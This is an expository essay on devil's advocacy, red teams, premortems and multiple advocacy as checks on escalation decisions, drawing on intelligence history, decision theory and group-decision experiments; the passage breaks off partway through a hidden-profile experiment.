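# Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems as checks on decisions to escalate

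## What these devices are and what they are meant to correct

Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems are organized ways of arguing against a judgement or plan before anyone acts on it. Armies, intelligence services and companies have adopted them, often after a serious mistake, in the hope of catching the next one in time. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* that officials in the US Intelligence Community (IC) called such an arrangement a "challenge mechanism" in the 1970s, and the term suits all three devices.

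The choices these devices might improve include escalation decisions, which are hard-to-reverse choices to start or intensify a contest. War is the familiar example. Once troops have crossed a border, the other side mobilises, people die, and pulling back has drawbacks that staying at home did not. A technology race can be similar. A government or company that sets out to build advanced AI before a rival does commits money and prestige, and may spur the rival to hurry. It usually also believes that it can move fast without losing control of what it builds. That belief is partly a judgement about its own abilities, as is a general staff's belief that its army will win.

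### Overconfidence, wishful thinking, groupthink and silence

Overconfidence is the best-studied of the errors that these devices are supposed to catch. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, split it into three errors that psychologists had often treated as one. Overestimation is an inflated view of one's own performance, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is an inflated view of one's rank, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers typically measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right number less than half the time. According to Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*,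 people know that they lack knowledge but do not know how to account for this in their estimates.

The three errors don't always occur together. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten questions right on a quiz, but it is very hard, and she and most of her classmates get two. Her impression of how she did is unreliable, so she reasonably estimates her score at somewhere between two and five. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her estimate for them stays closer to five. She therefore overestimates her own score but ranks herself too low. On an easy quiz, she would underestimate her score and rank herself too high. Moore and Healy developed this theory for quiz scores, and applying it to governments is speculative. If it does apply, a country could believe it is behind in a race and still overrate its ability to control a difficult new technology.

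People who advise on wars are often overconfident. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe to each estimate the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering "50%" to everything.

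In the survey, Friedman asked some officials for the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chances of the reverse. Average answers to such mirrored questions should sum to 100%. Across 280 questions they summed to 110%, so officials lean towards believing whatever statement they are asked about. Friedman connects this bias with mutual optimism, in which both sides overrate their chances in a war. Leaders who ask only "will this plan work?" in a meeting presumably invite the same bias.

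These were quick answers to survey questions about the world at large, not about plans on which the officials had staked their careers. The wider evidence is also less uniform than Friedman's numbers. In an earlier study that he cites, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence division and found them underconfident. Friedman suggests that the organisation around those analysts may have overcorrected their natural overconfidence. So the claim that officials are overconfident is much safer for their first impressions than for a finished assessment that colleagues have already reviewed. Reducing some of the bias also seems to take less effort than a red team, since officials who spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups gave more cautious and more accurate answers.

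Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true. It can produce overconfidence, but people can also be overconfident without it. The student in the example above was not wishing for anything and only lacked information. Better evidence should help someone who is misinformed, but it may do little for someone who is attached to the answer. People become attached to their plans. At the start of a project, according to an article in McKinsey Quarterly, "Everyone desperately wants to believe in the plan".

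In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. The group's cohesion leads members to censor their own doubts, pressure anyone who voices one, and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity. *The fog of certainty*, a 2017 Brookings essay on Israeli intelligence, treats hierarchical organisations that require discipline as especially exposed. Groups do not always make judgement worse, though. In the studies that Friedman reviews, mixed groups sometimes correct their members' errors, while like-minded groups tend to amplify them.

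Silence among subordinates is a simpler problem, because somebody in the room already knows what is wrong and keeps quiet. The US Army's school for red teaming, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), opens its *Red Team Handbook* with a plan that fails, perhaps because the most junior person present knew of a problem and was afraid to contradict a superior. McKinsey Quarterly adds that raising a problem at the start of a project can look disloyal, because that is usually the project's most harmonious moment. Silence calls for a different remedy from the other three errors. A device that makes it safe to speak can bring out only doubts that someone already holds.

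### How the devices work

A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the objection. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. In an intelligence service, the advocate might search earlier papers on a subject for weaknesses and write them up so that the analysts have to re-examine their main judgements. One American general proposed in 1974 to print the result as an annex, clearly labelled as an artificial position.

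The standing complaint about devil's advocates is that they are playing a part. Marchio reports that some intelligence managers thought the role pushes its holder into ever more extreme positions because everyone knows this. An authentic dissenter, who believes the objection he raises, may be more convincing, but no organisation can count on having one when it needs one.

In dialectical inquiry, one group presents the plan and its underlying assumptions. A second group starts from the opposite assumptions and develops a full counter-plan, and the two groups then debate in front of the decision-maker. The decision-maker hears what may be wrong with the plan, as they would from a devil's advocate, but also gets an alternative to consider. The closest equivalent in intelligence work is Team A/Team B analysis, which sets one view against its opposite. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft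 to Enable Homeland Security* traces that format to courtroom trials and school debates.

A red team plays the adversary or attacker to find weaknesses in a plan, a system or an assessment. It asks what a capable opponent would do, and sometimes does it in a test. The term is used loosely. The UFMCS handbook applies it to almost any structured questioning of a plan, and counts devil's advocacy and the premortem among red teaming's tools. An official who says that a red team has looked at something may therefore not mean that anyone played the enemy. In a war game, people play the opposing sides of a simulated conflict and make decisions in turn, which tests a plan against an opponent's replies as well as his first move.

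The premortem is the newest of the four and the least confrontational. In the version that the psychologist Gary Klein described for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the team first hears a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, including impolitic ones. Each person in turn, beginning with the project manager, reads out one reason until the list is complete, and the manager later reviews it for ways to strengthen the plan. The exercise deliberately uses the past tense, asking what *did* go wrong, so that a person who names a cause is completing the task rather than attacking the team. In one session that Klein reports, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that a piece of planning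 software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

| Device | Who objects | When | To what | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A person or unit assigned to the role | Once a prevailing view or draft exists | The main judgement and the evidence for it | To state a case; the decision-maker may ignore it |
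| Dialectical inquiry | A second group with its own counter-plan | Before the choice between plans | The assumptions under the plan | To offer a rival plan that the decision-maker can adopt |
| Red team | People playing the adversary or attacker | While the plan or system can still change | Weak points that an opponent could use | To report, and sometimes to attack in a test, as its charter from the leadership allows |
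| Premortem | Every member of the planning team | After the briefing, before work begins | The whole plan, imagined as a failure | To add to a list that the project manager reviews |

None of the four normally carries a veto. They affect a decision only by influencing the person making it, who is free to decide without them.

### Missing an attack and misjudging a contest

Organisations prescribe these devices for two quite different failures. The first is failing to foresee an attack, as Israel did before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. The second is starting a contest that one wrongly expects to win, as Israel did in Lebanon in 1982. A Brookings essay calls Israel's aims in that war, which included destroying the Palestine Liberation Organization and refashioning the region's politics, misguided and overly ambitious. The essay nonetheless treats both wars as cases of reliance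 on unexamined preconceptions and offers one set of remedies, including a separate session to challenge basic assumptions and an alternative concept kept in reserve.

This is partly right, because an untested assumption did harm in both cases, but the assumptions were about different things. Analysts trying to foresee an attack must judge an adversary who is hiding his intentions and may be planting false signs. Foreseeing a failed invasion also requires an own-side assessment, a judgement about one's own plan, capability or self-control. For example, someone must judge whether the supply lines will hold and whether the government will stop at its announced objective. In a technology race, the judgement might be whether a company would really delay a product that failed a safety test if a rival were a month behind.

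Judgements about the enemy and judgements about one's own plans overlap, because whether a plan works depends partly on what the enemy does. But an objector who says "Egypt may attack" contradicts the analysts, while one who says "our invasion will fail" contradicts the planners and quite possibly the leader who wants the invasion. The second objector should have an easier job in one respect, since the relevant facts are in the organisation's own files and nobody abroad is concealing them. Whether that outweighs the awkwardness of criticising one's superiors is an empirical question.

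Most of the record concerns the failure to foresee an attack, or more broadly judgements about an adversary. This is largely because intelligence services, which study foreign actors, have kept the fullest accounts of these devices. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of such methods, presents the problem as one of understanding "the intentions and capabilities of adversaries and other foreign actors". The American effort that Marchio describes likewise began with the failure to foresee the 1973 war. A decision to escalate depends on judgements about both the enemy and one's own side, so success in reading an enemy would be encouraging but indirect evidence that the same device could test a leader's confidence in his own side.

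### Five steps from objection to outcome

A device can do its job and still change nothing. It helps to separate five steps:

1. An objection is produced.
2. The people who decide hear it.
3. Their confidence moves.
4. The decision changes.
5. The outcome improves.

Writers on military warning already use a chain of this sort, which *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) takes from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. An intelligence service must collect signs of an enemy's action, analysts must interpret them correctly, leaders must act, and the action must be the right one. A failure at any step is enough for a surprise. Copple's account of Pearl Harbor shows that a warning can reach leaders early and still not prevent one. In American war games before 1941, the team playing Japan opened by striking Pearl Harbor with carrier aircraft, and in December 1940 an admiral in Hawaii warned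 the Navy's leadership of such a strike. A year later, the commanders in Hawaii were still waiting for clearer signs.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that major failures in judging military operations, planning strategy and warning of attack owe more to leaders' psychology than to analysts missing relevant data. He wrote that authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He put devil's advocacy among the remedies that either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. If he was right, a device that only produces more objections addresses the analysis leaders receive, which was already fairly sound, rather than how they respond to it.

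Evidence that a device works at an early step does not show that it works at a later one. An experiment that counts the flaws people find in a plan tests only the first step. A memo initialled by a minister is evidence about the second. Friedman's two-minute warning changed stated confidence, the third step, but no decision was at stake. An organisation's adoption of a device is weaker evidence than any of these. Marchio found that intelligence managers in 1974 were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real impact. Decades later, RAND noted that American agencies were strongly promoting structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures, such as devil's advocacy, for exposing assumptions and alternatives. It also noted that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved analysis.

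The fifth step is the hardest to observe. Friedman points out that if a general gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses it, nobody can tell from that one case whether the judgement was poor or the luck was bad. The usual solution is to average over many similar cases, but wars are too rare and too different from one another to make that easy. A changed decision doesn't settle the question either, because a government that drops a plan after an objection never finds out how the plan would have gone.

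## When an arranged objection should change a leader's mind

The more often someone would object to a good plan, the less their objection should lower a leader's confidence in the plan at hand. Everyone knows that a devil's advocate is assigned to object, so the mere fact of the objection is weaker evidence against the plan than an objection from a colleague who seldom complains.

### What an objection conveys

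A leader can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much weight to give an objection. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans that reach a leader are unsound, and that a reviewer objects to 80% of the unsound plans and 20% of the sound ones. She objects to 16 unsound plans and also to 16 sound ones, because there are four times as many sound plans. A plan that she objects to therefore has a 50% chance of being unsound, up from 20%. If she doesn't object, the chance falls to about 6%, because only 4 of the 68 plans she accepts are unsound.

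How much an objection should change a leader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the objection is if the plan is unsound than if it is sound. This reviewer is four times as likely to object when a plan is unsound, so her objection multiplies the odds of unsoundness by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and raises the chance from 20% to 50%. A devil's advocate who objects to every plan has a likelihood ratio of one, so the chance that the plan is unsound stays at 20%. A reviewer who objects to every unsound plan and to 90% of the sound ones is hardly better, since her objection raises the chance only to 22%.

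A devil's advocate can still be useful, but he must find fault with every plan, so the leader has to disregard the fact that he objected and consider what he said. His objections will presumably be stronger when the plan is bad. The complaint about slow software in Klein's premortem was useful because anyone could check it.

A leader can also learn from how well the plan's owners answer the objection. Suppose the advocate always objects, so the leader learns nothing from the objection alone, and the owners can answer it well for 90% of sound plans but only 40% of unsound ones. If they fail to answer it well, the chance that the plan is unsound rises from 20% to 60%. If they succeed, it falls to 10%.

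An arranged objection works only if someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) recalls a case from his years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. In late 1964, some of the officials planning air strikes on North Vietnam expected that six weeks of bombing would make its government ask for talks. Someone at a meeting asked what would happen if it didn't. The answer was that another four weeks of bombing would be enough. That reply should have lowered confidence in the plan, because it gave no reason to think that bombing would produce talks.

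### What a review is worth

A review is worth having only if the losses it prevents by stopping bad plans exceed the losses it causes by delaying good ones. Suppose that 20% of plans are unsound, that each unsound plan causes a loss of 100 units, and that the selective reviewer above catches 80% of them. If the leader acts on a quarter of the reviewer's objections, the average gain per plan is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 100 = 4 units.

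False alarms offset part of this gain. The reviewer objects to 20% of sound plans, and the leader acts on a quarter of those objections too. If holding up a sound plan loses 40, the average loss is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 40 = 1.6, which leaves a net gain of 2.4. The figures are invented, but varying them shows which improvements matter most.

| Reviewer | Gain from stopping unsound plans | Cost of delaying sound plans | Net value per plan |
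|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of unsound plans; leader acts on a quarter of objections | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Catches every unsound plan; leader acts on a quarter of objections | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Catches 80% of unsound plans; leader acts on half of objections | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Catches every unsound plan; leader acts on no objections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects to every plan; leader acts on a quarter of objections | 5 | 8 | −3 |

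Here, a leader who acts on half of the objections rather than a quarter adds more than perfect detection would. A reviewer whom nobody heeds adds nothing, however good her detection. If Betts was right about leaders, the share of objections they act on most needs to rise. The last row shows why leaders should not respond by acting on objections indiscriminately. Stopping a quarter of all plans because a devil's advocate objected is the same as stopping a quarter of them at random.

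Whether an objection should change the leader's mind also depends on how much would be lost by delaying a sound plan. If the loss were less than 25, the leader should delay every plan without waiting for a review, because a 20% chance of losing 100 would already be too much. If it were more than 100, the leader should go ahead even with a plan that had a 50% chance of being unsound, so this reviewer's objections should change nothing. A leader who thinks that a rival will win during any pause is in this second position. A useful objector would then question whether a pause would really do so much harm, since arguing about flaws in the plan would be mostly beside the point.

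The sums also leave out the possibility that planners prepare better plans when they expect a hard review, because this benefit would never show up as an objection that a leader acted on.

### Who has a reason to object

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer reports what she finds. Economists have built several models of when an adviser would report honestly, and when one would investigate at all. Their results are derived from assumptions rather than from observations of governments, so they can show what to look for but not how often it happens.

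Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why ordinary subordinates may not object. In the model, as restated in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and an employee can produce a better one with effort. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to her own estimate. An employee with some idea of what the boss thinks will then shade his report towards it. For example, if a general expects a campaign to last 30 days and the evidence points to 60, an analyst might report 45. This can happen even if the analyst isn't timid, because the reward that makes him work also gives him a reason to shade his report. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

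The result depends on the contract. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make an effort and to tell the truth. A ministry may not be able to write such a contract. But Prendergast's assumption that nobody can check the answer fits advice on war well, since the outcome may be years away and will reflect luck as well as judgement. When advice can't be checked, subordinates' agreement is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

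One remedy is to pay people to take sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, assume that a decision-maker can reward investigators only according to her final decision, not for the evidence they bring. If one investigator looks for evidence both for and against a change and finds strong evidence on each side, the two cancel out and the status quo stands. The status quo also stands if he does no work, so he gets the same reward either way. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes his way, both have a reason to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line, concludes that advocates who already favour a side also cost less to hire than impartial agents. The 1999 model gives no reason to expect much effort from a devil's advocate who gains nothing by winning the argument.

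Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, leave out rewards and ask whether disagreement alone makes an adviser work harder. In their model, a leader and an adviser want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser can put effort into finding evidence, which he can hide but not fake. The leader then makes the choice that best fits her beliefs.

Suppose a leader must choose how many weeks of supplies to send with an army. The leader expects a campaign of 4 weeks and the adviser expects 8. Che and Kartik measure the harm from a wrong choice by the square of the error, so without new evidence the adviser expects the 4-week gap to cause a harm of 16. Suppose also that any evidence he finds deserves as much weight as either person's initial belief. Sharing it would halve the gap to 2 weeks and reduce the resulting harm to 4, a reduction of 12. In general,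 if μ is the initial gap and ρ is the weight the evidence deserves, sharing it reduces the harm he expects by μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ², on top of the benefit of simply knowing more. An adviser who agrees with the leader has no such extra motive, because μ is zero.

The drawback of disagreement in the model is that the adviser will sometimes withhold evidence that supports the leader's view. The leader knows this, so when the adviser claims to have found nothing, she suspects him of hiding something and moves further from his position. That gives him another reason to bring her real evidence. Che and Kartik prove that, on balance, a leader does better with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly than with one who fully agrees. She should also keep the decision for herself, because an adviser who can decide alone has nobody to persuade.

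The paper mentions playing devil's advocate only as a way to imitate a difference of opinion when none exists. By its logic the imitation is poor, because an officer who privately accepts the plan does not expect further evidence to support the objection, and so lacks the motive that makes a real dissenter useful. An adviser who reads the facts as the leader does but has different goals hides evidence as a real dissenter would, but without the dissenter's motive to persuade. On this account, a leader considering an invasion should look for someone who shares her aims and thinks the invasion will fail.

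All of this requires evidence that the leader can verify. The leader can check some facts about their own side, such as fuel stocks or the number of trained crews, but not whether the government would stop at its announced objective.

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) considers how a subordinate's disagreement can influence a leader even if he never voices it. The leader, who knows the facts, chooses a project, and the subordinate carries it out. Both have their own preferences, and success depends on his effort as well as her choice. If he shares her preferences, she can follow them and still count on his effort. If his preferences differ, he will work hard only when he believes the facts support her order, which gives her a reason to follow the facts. Her orders also become more credible, because he knows she has this reason. The drawback is that he puts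 less effort into projects he dislikes. A 2005 version of the paper calls this force "passive resistance" in the chain of command.

A general who must lead the invasion has this kind of influence, and so do allies whose bases it needs. An advisory unit has only its arguments, and the leader may be motivated not to listen. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who feel comfort or distress now about what they expect to happen later, and so can gain by misreading bad news. Denial can spread through a group when one member's denial makes a bad outcome worse for the others, because facing the facts then becomes more painful for them. A sound objection may then meet the most resistance in the projects that are going worst.

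### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George wanted leaders to build their whole system of advice around disagreement that already existed. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972), he asked how a president could turn departments' quarrels over policy into balanced analysis. He gave the executive three tasks: to make sure that the advocates cover the range of interesting options, to make up for differences in the resources they need to argue well, and to spot breakdowns in the process before they distort the choice. George called this a "mixed system" because it keeps the competition of ordinary bureaucratic politics but puts somebody in charge of it.

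This arrangement has two advantages over a devil's advocate, both of which the economic models would predict. The advocates mostly believe what they say, and their departments have a stake in the result. It also corrects an imbalance in resources that Bayes' rule alone does not address. If a defence ministry has a thousand planners and the doubters have two people, the doubters may miss the flaw in a bad plan, and the leader will mistake their thin case for a sign that the plan is sound.

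Destler (1972), of the Brookings Institution, replied with a comment on the "limits and costs" of multiple advocacy, and George answered in a rejoinder. Some limits follow from the three tasks. Balancing the debate takes time that a president may not have in a crisis, and it depends on the goodwill of a person who may already want the war. Thomson observed that the more sensitive an issue became and the higher it rose, the more completely senior generalists shut out the specialists, which suggests that a meeting could have an advocate for every option but nobody who knew much about Vietnam.

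The president can delegate the balancing. Moens's thesis on the Carter years, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studies the official who oversees the process on the president's behalf. The job is awkward for anyone with a policy of their own to promote. Three decades after George's article, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* described presidents as trying to avoid both too much conformity and destructive conflict among their advisers. It judged devil's advocacy "of some help" against conformity, despite serious difficulties in putting it into practice.

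### The domesticated dissenter

Thomson thought an administration could give dissent a regular hearing and be less affected by it as a result. He called this the "domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wants to stay on the inside, and his colleagues want a clear conscience, so they make him feel at home. Thomson admitted feeling some pride when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove". President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The most senior example was George Ball, an undersecretary of state whose colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam.

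Ball believed his objections, but domestication turns an authentic dissenter like him into something like an assigned one. Once colleagues expect a man to object at every meeting, they no longer learn much from the fact that he objects, even though he would not have objected to a better policy. His arguments are as good as before, but his colleagues now have an easy reason not to examine them.

Dissenters contribute to this when they fall into what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap, keeping quiet or giving way on one issue to preserve their influence for the next. The administration also assigned its doubters to public relations because they were good at soothing outside critics. Thomson himself was assigned to work on a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he argued unsuccessfully for adding a question mark to the title.

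His account is one insider's reading of other people's motives. He assumed that Ball felt good after speaking and that the others felt good for having listened. He also allowed that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent. His account therefore offers only a hypothesis that hearing an objection can leave a leader more committed. Experiments that compare assigned with authentic dissent test part of this idea better.

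In the earlier example, a good answer to the devil's advocate halved the chance that a plan was unsound, but only because bad plans were harder to defend. If the planners judge their own answers and always find them satisfactory, the hearing gives no information about whether the plan is sound, but a leader who mistakes it for a real test will still lower his estimate of the risk.

If a plan has a 35% chance of being unsound, and the losses are still 100 for going ahead with an unsound plan and 40 for holding up a sound one, the expected loss is 35 from going ahead and 26 from holding back. The leader should therefore hold back. After the hearing, he believes the chance is about 19%, so going ahead seems better and he approves a plan he would have stopped if nobody had objected. Because the chance is still 35%, the ritual has raised his expected loss by 9, whereas the reviewer whom everyone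 ignored did not add to it.

Having someone other than the planners judge the answers would help correct this mistake. It would do less about the clear conscience that Thomson described, because a leader can feel entitled to go ahead after a full hearing even without thinking that the plan has become safer.

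## Laboratory experiments on devil's advocates

Researchers can test how an objection affects a decision by giving many groups the same problem, arranging an objection in some of them, and comparing the decisions. A government that hears an objection cannot make this comparison, because it never finds out what it would have decided without one. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in the fifty years after a well-known 1969 paper on dialectical inquiry. In most of the experiments described here, groups that used one of these procedures made better decisions than groups that talked until they agreed. However, people seem to think less openly in response to an assigned objector than to someone who believes the objection, even when both use the same words.

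### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, participants study a business case and recommend what the company should do. In some groups, a devil's advocate criticises the first recommendation. Other groups use dialectical inquiry, discuss the case until they reach consensus, or receive an expert's plan. Judges then rate the recommendations, and sometimes the assumptions behind them. In another kind of experiment, participants predict a number from several clues, and the researcher compares their predictions with the true value. Some experiments have the participants argue among themselves, while others only give them a prepared critique to read. Fjermestad found that the results depend partly on these design choices.

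In an experiment, somebody is certain to object and the people deciding have agreed to listen, so the first two of the five steps from objection to outcome are guaranteed. The experimenter can then measure whether their confidence and their decision change, using the score as a proxy for the outcome. A good result therefore shows that an objection helps people who are willing to listen to it. It does not answer Betts's complaint that leaders hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Fjermestad points out that leadership clearly plays a part in the case studies of real organisations but is missing from the experiments.

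The groups in the experiments are also mostly students. Their careers don't depend on the plan, they work on it for an hour or two, and the reward for a right answer may be a chance to win a music voucher. These differences could bias the results in either direction. People might weigh an objection more carefully when lives depend on it, but a student who has held an opinion for twenty minutes probably gives it up more easily than a minister who has defended it for a year. The experiments are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much a devil's advocate would help with an escalation decision.

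### Comparisons with consensus and expert advice

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner's *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning rather than students. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported more rethinking of their own assumptions and recommendations. The two procedures did equally well. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had compared the same three approaches, and Fjermestad lists that study among those in which both procedures improved decisions.

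The managers who had argued were less willing to accept their group's decision. This could matter a good deal if a plan goes ahead, because the people who lost the argument may have to carry it out and may put less effort into it, as in the model by Landier and colleagues. Low acceptance should do less harm if the group drops the plan, because not acting requires little enthusiasm.

As the managers gained experience with a procedure, they made better decisions in less time and reacted to it more favourably. This was true of all three approaches, so it doesn't favour devil's advocacy, but it suggests that a group using a devil's advocate for the first time in a crisis will benefit less than a group that is used to having one. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through years of use. Thomson's domesticated dissenters had been objecting to the same colleagues about the same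 war for a long time, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Researchers have disputed whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk (1989) tried to resolve the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* by statistically pooling the results of separate studies, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. In a later experiment, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. Fjermestad's review likewise found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, whereas case studies of organisations support dialectical inquiry. Case studies are weaker evidence of an effect because they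 usually have no comparison group that did without the procedure, but they involve managers making decisions that matter to them.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no clear-cut answer. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical-inquiry groups but took longer to write their plans. The researchers had also sorted participants by cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see a problem from several sides. When members scored low on this, devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations than the other groups produced, and to less equal participation. Each combination of procedure and cognitive complexity had only about six groups, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but it is plausible that some groups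 can find faults in a plan without being able to produce a better one.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from dissent. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites two reviews, including Schwenk (1990), as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. It adds that the cause might be the structure these procedures impose on discussion. A group with a devil's advocate has to state its recommendation, hear it criticised and reconsider it. A group told only to write down its assumptions and reconsider the plan an hour later might do just as well, presumably with less quarrelling. Experiments that compare devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus can't rule this out.

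### Assigned and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments to see whether an assigned objection works as well as a sincere one. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case, which Nemeth had chosen because everyone would favour a low award. Each participant saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award, and in some groups the participants knew that the experimenter had asked this person to play devil's advocate. The arguments for a high award were the same whether or not the person had been assigned that role.

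Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. This fits Thomson's suspicion that hearing an official dissenter can leave people more settled in their view.

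Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate appears to have the opposite of the intended effect. Her account better supports a weaker claim, that a devil's advocate is less useful than a sincere dissenter. In it, she compares participants who faced a devil's advocate with those who faced a sincere dissenter, but doesn't give the corresponding result for those who heard no dissent. A devil's advocate could therefore still be better than no dissenter.

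The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes the objection. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. The dissenter was authentic in one condition, and in the others she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she was arguing, or known to be the same. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones, and results did not differ between the three devil's advocate conditions.

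Surprisingly, the devil's advocate who was known to believe her case had less effect than the dissenter whom nobody had assigned. An assigned objection is usually weak evidence because the person would have made it whatever she believed, but here everyone knew that she had held the view from the start. If participants had cared only about evidence, the two should have had much the same effect. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone differently once they know she is playing a part, because they can't persuade her to change her position. If so, a general who appoints his most sincere critic as official devil's advocate may make her less influential.

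Neither experiment measured whether people decided better. A longer list of solutions is useful only if the group then picks a good one. As Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues point out, more creative solutions aren't necessarily better, and reading a dissenting opinion alone may differ from arguing about it in a group. Nemeth kept the arguments identical to isolate the effect of the role, but outside a laboratory they will differ. A devil's advocate with a staff and access to the files might make a much better case than a lone dissenter, and this could outweigh the disadvantage of the role.

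*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied groups whose members could talk to one another. The researchers asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations which option they favoured, then put them in groups of three. In some groups all three agreed, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from searching mainly for information that supported their favoured option, partly because it made members less confident. This suggests that an objection has to make people less sure of themselves before they look for evidence that they are wrong.

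These experiments give a leader good reason to look for someone who already disagrees before assigning anyone to argue the other side. Che and Kartik's model supports the same choice, because in it a real dissenter works harder to find evidence. In the experiments, listeners also worked harder when the dissent was real.

### When each member holds part of the answer

Sometimes a group has the facts that would show its plan to be a mistake, but they are scattered among its members. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which divide information among members so that they are likely to favour a wrong answer at first and can find the right one only by pooling what they know. In an early version by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was divided.

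Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used such a task to find out whether real disagreement helps. Groups of three students chose a long-haul pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten good or bad attributes. Candidate C was clearly the best, but nobody could easily see this from their own sheet:

| Candidate | All ten attributes | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
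| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |

Each member knew every good point about the weaker candidates and only a third of the bad ones. For C, each knew every bad point and fewer than half of the good ones. In a pretest, only 11% of students chose C when given the members' sheets, whereas 87% did when they had all the information.

The researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred and assigned them to groups based on their answers. A dissenter may help by being right or simply by disagreeing, and this design let the researchers separate the two effects, which are usually mixed up.

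| Group | Groups choosing C | Share |
|---|---|---|
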